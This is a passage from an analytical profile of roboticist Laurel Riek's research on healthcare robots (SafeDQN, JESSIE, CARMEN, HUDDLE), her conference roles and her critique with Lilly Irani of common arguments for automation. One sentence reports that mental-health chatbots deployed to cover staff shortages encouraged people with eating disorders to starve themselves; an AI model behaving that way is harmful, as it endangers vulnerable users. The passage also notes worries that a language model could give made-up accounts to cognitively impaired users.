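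Taylor and colleagues also reported that SafeDQN found significantly shorter paths. This is odd, because Dijkstra's algorithm always finds the shortest path. No method can find a shorter one between the same two points under the same rules, so the runs must have differed in some way. The averages are almost identical, at between 11 and 12 steps for all three methods. The comparison also somewhat favored SafeDQN, since the other two methods had no information about patients. Dijkstra's algorithm can count the same penalties as extra distance, and would then steer around urgent cases too.

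The labels are a bigger problem, because software sorted the clips into urgent and less urgent by counting the people in them, and no clinician checked whether the busy scenes showed the sicker patients. The results therefore show that the robot can avoid crowded, hectic places. That may well be enough for a delivery robot, but it would treat a stroke patient being cared for quietly by one nurse as less urgent. Taylor and colleagues planned to try the method on a real robot in a medical training centre, and acknowledged that blocked views and patients' privacy would make cameras difficult to use in a real department.

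During the pandemic, the lab also worked on telepresence robots, which are mobile robots that let a remote person see, hear and speak through them. Riek describes them as low-cost, open-source machines that keep health workers safe and reach patients in places with few resources. *Selected Press* lists a $1.2 million grant in January 2021 for telemanipulation robots, which also let the remote person handle objects.

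### Designing with dementia caregivers

The lab's work on homes began with caregivers. By late 2018 Riek was working with community health workers and designing robots with family caregivers and people with dementia, according to the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering's *The future of healthcare robotics* (2018). In this approach, called community-based design, the people who would live or work with a technology help decide what is built. Sanika Moharana, Alejandro Panduro, Lee and Riek published the first results in 2019 as *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*.

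The caregivers designed robots to relieve their own stress and to create more joyful moments, so caregivers as well as patients are users of the robots. An engineer who started from a list of symptoms would probably build something to remind or monitor the patient. In a second paper, in 2021, Connie Guan, Anya Bouzida and colleagues modeled the design of caregiver support on community health, aiming for health equity. Riek's summary of the lab's projects lists robots that support caregivers at mealtimes and robots for cognitive training.

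So the caregivers changed which jobs the lab thought worth giving to a robot. It is harder to show that they changed a finished machine. As of May 2025, the bibliography dblp listed no paper by Riek whose title mentions a home trial of a mealtime robot. The lab made the most progress with robots for people at an earlier stage, who have mild cognitive impairment, and the published papers on those robots show that users and clinicians changed the design.

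### Programming a robot with cards

Mild cognitive impairment lies between ordinary ageing and dementia. About a fifth of people over 65 have it, and up to 15% of them develop dementia each year. When the lab began this work, no drug had been shown to slow that progression, but training can help people cope, for instance by teaching them to keep a calendar or always leave their keys in the same place. The training has to fit the person, and clinicians don't have time to learn to program a robot for each patient.

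*JESSIE* (Kubota, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that lets clinicians program a robot with cards. Blue cards stand for activities, such as a greeting, a number game or a mindfulness exercise, and the clinician lays them out in order. Orange cards stand for things the robot can sense, such as touch, and the clinician puts the desired reaction underneath. Markers on the cards let the software read the layout.

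The software then translates the layout into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time that uses operators such as "always", "next" and "until". An orange "if touched" card above a "tell a joke" card becomes, roughly, "always, if someone touches the robot, it tells a joke". A second program searches for a controller, a set of states and rules for moving between them, that satisfies all the statements. If it finds one, the controller is certain to follow the specification, and the clinician never has to write a loop or a condition. The guarantee covers only the logic, not the reliability of the touch sensor or the usefulness of the exercise.

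Six clinical researchers tried the system with Kuri, a small social robot. Most were neuropsychologists, and none had programmed a robot before. All six made a working session, taking 2 minutes 15 seconds on average. They gave the system 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which is a very high score. Kubota and colleagues later ran a clinician's program on a different robot, a TurtleBot 2, by replacing only the parts specific to Kuri.

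The automatic translation wasn't ready in time for the study, so a researcher converted the cards by hand, though the released software automates this step. The clinicians mostly built plain sequences, averaging seven activity cards and less than one sensor card per program. Kubota and colleagues said that beginners can already program sequences with existing tools, and that their own method helps most when there are several conditions to satisfy. The study shows that clinicians like the cards, but it hardly tested the logic behind them, and no patient used the programs.

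### A week with CARMEN

The features the clinicians wanted in JESSIE included speech, more varied feedback and a way for several health professionals to program the same robot. For its next system, the lab put more effort into making the robot run unattended. In *CARMEN* (2024), Bouzida, Kubota and colleagues described a cognitively assistive robot, which helps a person practise skills such as memory and planning or compensate for difficulties with them. They based it on FLEXI, a tabletop robot kit from the University of Washington, with a screen for a face and a tablet for the user's answers.

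CARMEN delivers an existing course of compensatory cognitive training, which teaches ways to work around a poor memory rather than trying to restore it. In each session the robot greets the person, introduces a strategy, explains an activity, runs it, comments on the result and says goodbye. One strategy is overlearning, which means continuing to practise something well after getting it right. The robot works without an internet connection, since many older people don't have a reliable one, and it doesn't record sound or video. It also praises effort more than scores. *TAILORED* (Riek, Twamley and Chaudhuri, 2022) had put "Reward perseverance over performance" first among eight design patterns for such robots, a sensible priority when a user's abilities may be declining.

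Three clinicians first had the robot at home for a week. They found it unsettling that its face was always on, so the team made the screen go black when the robot was idle. The team also added a timer to the brainstorming exercise to stop people from skipping ahead, and dropped a strategy for weighing pros and cons because the clinicians thought it was too hard to do with a robot.

Three retired people with mild cognitive impairment, with an average age of 70, then each had CARMEN for a week. Two finished all nine sessions, and the third, who had Parkinson's disease, finished five. One participant used overlearning to memorise a Bible verse, which they had not tried to do before, and used a mindfulness exercise to get to sleep. The same participant estimated that about three quarters of the strategies were already familiar. The participants' usability scores averaged 67 out of 100 but varied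 greatly, and one participant may have been rating the exercises rather than the robot.

All three wanted more interaction, and they expected the robot to understand speech. One suggested that CARMEN should offer words when a person is stuck making an acronym. Riek was wary of this, and said in UC San Diego's *Meet CARMEN, a Robot That Helps People with Mild Cognitive Impairment* that "the user still needs to do the bulk of the work". Bouzida and colleagues were also cautious about adding a large language model, since it might give a made-up account of a strategy to someone who would have trouble noticing the error.

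The trial showed that CARMEN runs in a home and that some people will use it. With three users and no comparison group, it couldn't show that the robot improves anyone's memory or daily life. By Riek's 2017 standard, the next test would compare CARMEN with the same robot switched off or, perhaps more usefully, with the same exercises on a tablet alone.

The trial was also short, with CARMEN staying for only one week. In November 2017, the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering (2017) reported that Riek wanted to put a robot in someone's home for six months so that it could learn from a person and change with them. One week is too short to find out whether people lose interest once the novelty wears off, or whether the robot can adapt as someone's condition changes. CARMEN does save data on how each person uses it, which is a start on adaptation, and the team planned to put it in more homes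 next.

### HUDDLE, recent work and former students

Riek leads HUDDLE, her largest project, which the Office of Naval Research funds through a Defense Department programme for research across several universities. The $7.5 million award was announced in 2022. Ismael describes the project's subject as how people and robots can work together better in a medical emergency or a disaster. The project follows a smaller grant on the same problem. According to UC San Diego Computer Science and Engineering's *NSF Funds CSE Professor to Model Human-Robot Teamwork in Uncertain Environments* (2017), Riek and Christopher Amato of Northeastern University shared $750,000 over three years to develop ways of coordinating teams of people and robots in places like emergency departments.

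Such groups are action teams, in which specialists work together briefly and under pressure. In the Notre Dame work on synchronous joint action, the robot knew the dance and only had to time its movements. During a resuscitation, nobody knows exactly what will happen next, so the robot must also decide whether to act without being asked. In a 2024 paper, Rabeya Jamshad, Arthi Haripriyan, Riek and colleagues examined how a robot's initiative affects teamwork.

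The lab presented nine papers at HRI that year, and the CARMEN paper was nominated for best paper. Others covered GARRY, a robot for people relearning to walk after a stroke, remotely operated robots for people with Long Covid, and the privacy of patients around social robots. As of May 2025, dblp listed one paper by Riek from that year, written with Lilly Irani, about arguments over automation. Riek's current projects are in acute care, neurorehabilitation and home health.

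Several former members now lead their own research. Taylor is an assistant professor at Cornell Tech. Lee was an assistant professor at Michigan State University in 2024, when the two received a best paper nomination at HRI for a paper on the crash cart. Alyssa Kubota, who led JESSIE and shared first authorship of the CARMEN paper, went to San Francisco State University. Tariq Iqbal, who finished a doctorate in San Diego in 2017, became an assistant professor at the University of Virginia and has worked on predicting the movements of several people at once so that robots can work close to them.

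## Conference leadership, an endowed chair and arguments about automation, 2020 to 2026

### Conferences and journals

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so the volunteers who run them strongly influence what the field reads. Riek started with smaller jobs at HRI, handling publications in 2015, publicity in 2016, and late-breaking reports and workshops for 2017, according to *Conference Leadership*, a list on Riek's website. Riek was also an at-large member of HRI's steering committee from 2015 to 2018. A steering committee oversees a conference from year to year, while a new team organises each meeting. At ICRA, a large robotics conference, the committee shortlists dates and locations, sets policy and reviews the budget, according to IEEE RAS's *ICRA Steering Committee*. HRI's committee presumably does much the same.

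Riek was program co-chair of HRI in 2020, helping to run the peer review that decides which papers are accepted. HRI uses double-blind review for full papers, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, and refers exceptional cases to the program chairs. The 2020 meeting, with the theme "Real World Human-Robot Interaction", was due to take place from 23 to 26 March in Cambridge, where Riek had earned a doctorate. The organisers cancelled it because of the pandemic and replaced it with recorded talks and online discussions. The online version opened on 6 April (Hauert, 2020, *Human Robot Interaction conference launches online*). The papers were still published, in proceedings that Riek co-edited.

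Three years later Riek and Ginevra Castellano, who had organised the AFFINE workshops together, were general co-chairs of HRI 2023, held in Stockholm from 13 to 16 March. They planned the conference so that people could attend in person or online. The theme was "HRI for all", and the organisers asked researchers to think about inclusion both in their methods and in who felt welcome in the field.

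Those posts have ended, but Riek still appears to hold two editorial ones. Riek has been an editor for ICRA, responsible for papers on human-robot interaction, since 2023, and an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* since 2017. An associate editor typically finds reviewers for a paper and recommends whether to accept it. The journal succeeded the one whose first issue carried Riek's Wizard of Oz review. Riek's list and the faculty profile from the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering both show the two posts as continuing, but neither source is dated.

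### The chair and the class

UC San Diego (2024) announced on 6 August 2024 that Riek held one of its new endowed chairs, which are professorships funded by the income from a gift. The gift came from Irwin and Joan Jacobs, according to UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering's *18 Endowed Chairs*. Irwin Jacobs co-founded Qualcomm, which had paid for Riek's doctoral studentship. Each chair honours an early member of the engineering faculty, and Riek is the first to hold the one honouring David R. Miller.

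In spring 2026, Riek taught a class on human-robot interaction for undergraduates and graduate students. *Puppy Bots and Bot Tour Guides* (Patringenaru, 2026) described the projects, in which groups programmed a robot to interact with people in a setting of their choice. One robot danced on command, and another behaved like a puppy, sometimes happy and sometimes sad. Four undergraduates gave a TurtleBot a detailed map so it could answer visitors' questions and lead them to labs and offices on one floor of an engineering building. Two others turned Pupper, a small doglike robot, into a host for party games and found that synchronizing its vision and touch sensors was the hardest part.

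Riek wanted the students to think about how to build a robot that interacts effectively with people, and asked, "What does it mean to put human-robot interaction into practice?" The groups therefore had to test their robots with users. The party-game team had found only two testers when Patringenaru visited.

### What assembly workers like about their jobs

Riek's published work on employment began with *Consider the Human Work Experience When Integrating Robotics in the Workplace* (2019), for which Katherine Welfare, Matthew Hallowell, Julie Shah and Riek interviewed 50 assembly-line workers face to face at a manufacturing plant. They asked what was good and bad about the job before asking where a robot might fit. The workers liked the company of other people, moving about, making their own decisions, solving problems, variety, and building things with their hands. They complained mainly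 about health and safety, being rushed and repetition.

An engineer who looks only for inefficiency could easily automate a task that workers value. A robot that fetches parts saves a worker an interruption, but the walk to the parts store may have been the worker's only exercise and conversation of the morning. Welfare and colleagues suggested ways for robots to reduce workers' complaints and preserve what they enjoyed. The study covers a single plant and records what workers expected, so it can't show whether a robot chosen this way would make the job better. A company could still use the findings to decide what to ask about before buying a robot.

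### Five arguments for automation

Riek made a broader case with Lilly Irani, a UC San Diego colleague in communication who studies the people behind AI training data. *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025), named after the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, sets out to refute five arguments that Riek and Irani often hear from technologists. They presented it at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They borrowed its form from union organisers, who "inoculate" workers by presenting an argument that management will make, along with the answer to it. Riek and Irani call the paper a motivated literature review, meaning that it argues for one side, and they limit it mainly to places like North America, where companies have plenty of capital and unions are weak.

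The first argument is that nobody wants the jobs anyway. Roboticists talk about "dull, dirty and dangerous" work, a phrase that Riek and Irani trace to a Japanese expression for jobs that fell largely to migrants and the lower classes. They concede that robots suit some of this work, such as clearing hazardous waste or landmines, but argue that poor pay, lack of time and lack of respect often make a job bad when its tasks would otherwise be tolerable. Childcare, for example, is dirty but can be safe and satisfying. Their best evidence comes from social scientists who found that oil-rig workers, sanitation workers and gravediggers usually see themselves in a positive light despite the stigma of their occupations.

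People may be proud of a job and still want to hand over parts of it, as a gravedigger might welcome a mechanical digger, but engineers have rarely checked. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 919 robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase. Only 2.7% defined any of the three words, and 8.7% named an actual job. The most common examples were pilot, soldier and farmer, though many people want to be pilots.

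Nakajima and colleagues would still keep the phrase as a starting point, provided that engineers ask workers and look at injury data. Those data need careful interpretation, since by some estimates official databases miss up to 70% of workplace injuries. Keeping the phrase on these terms is more useful than dropping it, because engineers could also find dangerous jobs that nobody has thought of automating.

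Riek and Irani answer the second argument, that labour shortages make robots necessary, by saying that shortages mostly have causes a robot won't fix. They cite the UC Berkeley Labor Center's account of public services, in which low taxes lead to small budgets and understaffing, and staff then leave because of the workload and compulsory overtime. They also report that when companies offered chatbots to make up for a lack of mental health care, some of the chatbots encouraged people with eating disorders to starve themselves.

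This works well for jobs that people have left and might return to. It is weaker where the population is ageing, because higher pay for carers draws them from other employers without adding anyone of working age. A country could find more workers through immigration or by recruiting people who aren't working, but it might reasonably want robots as well. Japan is the obvious example of an ageing country, but Riek and Irani discuss it mainly as an example of a government looking for new markets for its robot makers.

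Many roboticists, including Riek in the 2017 article on healthcare, favour machines that take over lifting and fetching and leave the rest to people. The third claim that Riek and Irani criticise is that this kind of augmentation prevents job losses. Their main evidence comes from the management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski, who described human resources staff at JP Morgan Chase and perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise working closely with AI tools meant to assist them. After a year, both groups had unwittingly trained the tools to do key parts of their jobs.

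Two companies can show that augmentation sometimes turns into automation, but not how often, and losing parts of a job isn't the same as losing the job. Riek and Irani's other example is a nursing home in Japan that tried Hug, a robot that helps to move patients. It ended up in a closet within days because residents found it uncomfortable and carers wanted to use their own hands. This is a good reason to consult carers first, but it doesn't support the argument about displacement because Hug displaced nobody.

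The fourth argument is that automation creates new and better jobs. Riek and Irani reply that much of the new work is fauxtomation, or work presented as automated that depends on hidden human labour. Staff at self-checkouts hurry between machines, entering override codes and cleaning the glass. At an automated recycling plant, workers have to step in when bags wet from rain confuse the software. In Siegel Family Endowment's *The Human in the Loop*, Pegah Moradi describes interviews with cashiers across the United States, many of whom now watch self-checkout machines, often while still running a till.

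Riek and Irani use Amazon's warehouses as their example of physical work. Mobile robots bring shelves to workers, and software sets the pace. They report high injury rates there. They contrast this with a German workshop that the journalist Simon Head visited, where skilled machinists with a strong union decided how to use advanced machine tools. On this account, whether a job is good depends more on who controls the machine than on the machine itself. That seems right, although one workshop in a country with a long craft tradition is weak evidence.

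*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) reports a less gloomy picture than the Amazon example suggests. It surveyed more than 9,000 workers in several countries, who were generally more positive than negative about new technology's effects on their safety, autonomy, pay and job security. A survey of workers will tend to miss people who lost their work to automation. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that automation usually makes jobs worse, and a paper arguing that engineers should listen to workers needs to address them.

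The last argument is that automation will give everyone more leisure. Riek and Irani answer with the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's work on household appliances. Washing machines made laundry faster, but American women didn't spend less time on housework, because standards of cleanliness rose. They argue that employers similarly fill the time that machines save.

Riek and Irani go too far in saying that automation "does not reduce work hours". In the 1870s, full-time workers in industrial countries commonly worked about 3,000 hours a year, far more than today, and without the rise in productivity since then, shorter hours would have meant much lower living standards. But workers got the shorter week largely through unions and legislation, which fits their underlying claim that people need bargaining power to turn productivity into free time.

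### Have new jobs kept up?

In answering the fourth argument, Riek and Irani state that displacement has outweighed the creation of new work "for the last 30 years". This is their most disputable claim, and their source is a book by the law professor Cynthia Estlund rather than economists' data.

The claim has a basis in economics. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo split the change in US demand for labour into several parts, including displacement, when machines take over tasks that people used to do, and reinstatement, when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. From 1947 to 1987, displacement cut demand by about 0.48% a year and reinstatement added about 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were about 0.70% and 0.35%. MIT Technology Review describes a report with a similar message, that computers often replace workers without creating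 further opportunities.

These figures don't count jobs, however. Automation also makes goods cheaper, so people buy more of them and companies hire for the tasks that remain. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure that effect separately. US payrolls grew by more than 40 million over the same thirty years. Acemoglu and Restrepo also infer the two effects indirectly, from changes in the share of each industry's income that goes to workers, after adjusting for wages and prices. If that share falls because a few firms have come to dominate an industry, the method may count the fall as displacement.

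In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared US census lists of job titles from different decades and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. This contradicts Riek and Irani if they mean that the new jobs never came. The paper also supports them on who benefits, because new work since 1980 has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, with much less in the middle. Autor and colleagues also found that automation has eroded demand for labour faster since 1980.

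The bank teller is a common counterexample. Tech Brew (2021) repeats the story that cash machines, introduced in 1969, made branches cheaper to open, so the number of US tellers rose from under 200,000 in 1970 to over 400,000 a decade later. That growth came before the thirty years in dispute, and cash machines were still rare for most of that decade. There were 449,000 tellers in 2019, not many more than in 1980, although far more people in the country were working by then.

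The first evidence on how generative AI affects employment is mixed. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That October, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. AI has improved a great deal since then, so neither result is much of a guide to employment at the end of 2026.

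Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the falls were concentrated where AI mostly automates tasks rather than assisting people. This somewhat weakens Riek and Irani's third rebuttal, because it suggests that augmentation makes a difference, at least for the first few years.

So the thirty-year claim is defensible for tasks in the United States up to 2017, but Riek and Irani's wording suggests that it is about the number of jobs, and that would make it wrong. Their argument doesn't depend on a claim about the number of jobs, and would have been stronger if they had used the finding that new work has gone mostly to the top and bottom of the pay scale, since few displaced workers can retrain as professionals.

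### Doubts about the robots

Writing for a conference in April 2025, Riek and Irani also said they thought AI and robots were nowhere near ready for mass deployment. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind recent AI, had brought big advances, they said, but left "possibly insurmountable" problems. Robots lacked enough correct data from the real world, homes and workplaces were unpredictable, sensors were unreliable and hardware was fragile.

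That judgement no longer holds for AI software, which companies have deployed on an enormous scale. Robots have progressed more slowly, but in April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, which makes "insurmountable" look too strong. When 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid NEO that October, it planned to have remote staff guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do, which is close to what Riek and Irani mean by fauxtomation. Nautilus reports that at a robotics conference in China, most of the thousands of people at a staged debate voted that humanoids would not replace most human workers by 2050. Robots could still put many people out of work without replacing most workers.

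### Riek's own robots

Riek and Irani note that the paper bears directly on the lab's work in hospitals. When the lab took a prototype delivery robot into a busy hospital, after years of design work with the staff, the first thing a nurse said was, "Oh, you're here to take my job away." Others called the robot cute and took selfies with it. One of them wore a badge with the slogan "Trust Nurses, Not AI", from a campaign by the largest nurses' union in the United States.

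They report that staff in the hospital and in a factory worried about losing their jobs but also thought of ways robots could improve their working conditions. They mention Riek's earlier idea of a robot that helps nurses to challenge a doctor's mistake as a way of using the technology on workers' behalf. They don't conclude that Riek should stop, but they reject the assumption that pleasing the people in a study is enough when those people think the robot is there for management's benefit. The 2014 code of ethics had concentrated on how practitioners and their robots should treat people, and here Riek also considers who has power over the workplace.

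They therefore recommend that researchers slow the development of automation so that more people can shape it, and give workers a say in whether it enters a workplace at all, including as part of a research project. They also want technologists to engage with unions and other institutions, learn from efforts in the Global South, put good jobs and good results ahead of productivity or profit in their designs, and examine how automation affects their own work.

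This is a coherent position for someone who builds robots, but a university lab can carry out only part of it. Riek can let nurses redesign a delivery robot or turn it down during a study. If the robot works, a hospital can later buy it and cut the staff who used to make the deliveries. Helping to design the robot gives nurses no right to prevent those cuts, though a union contract could give them one.
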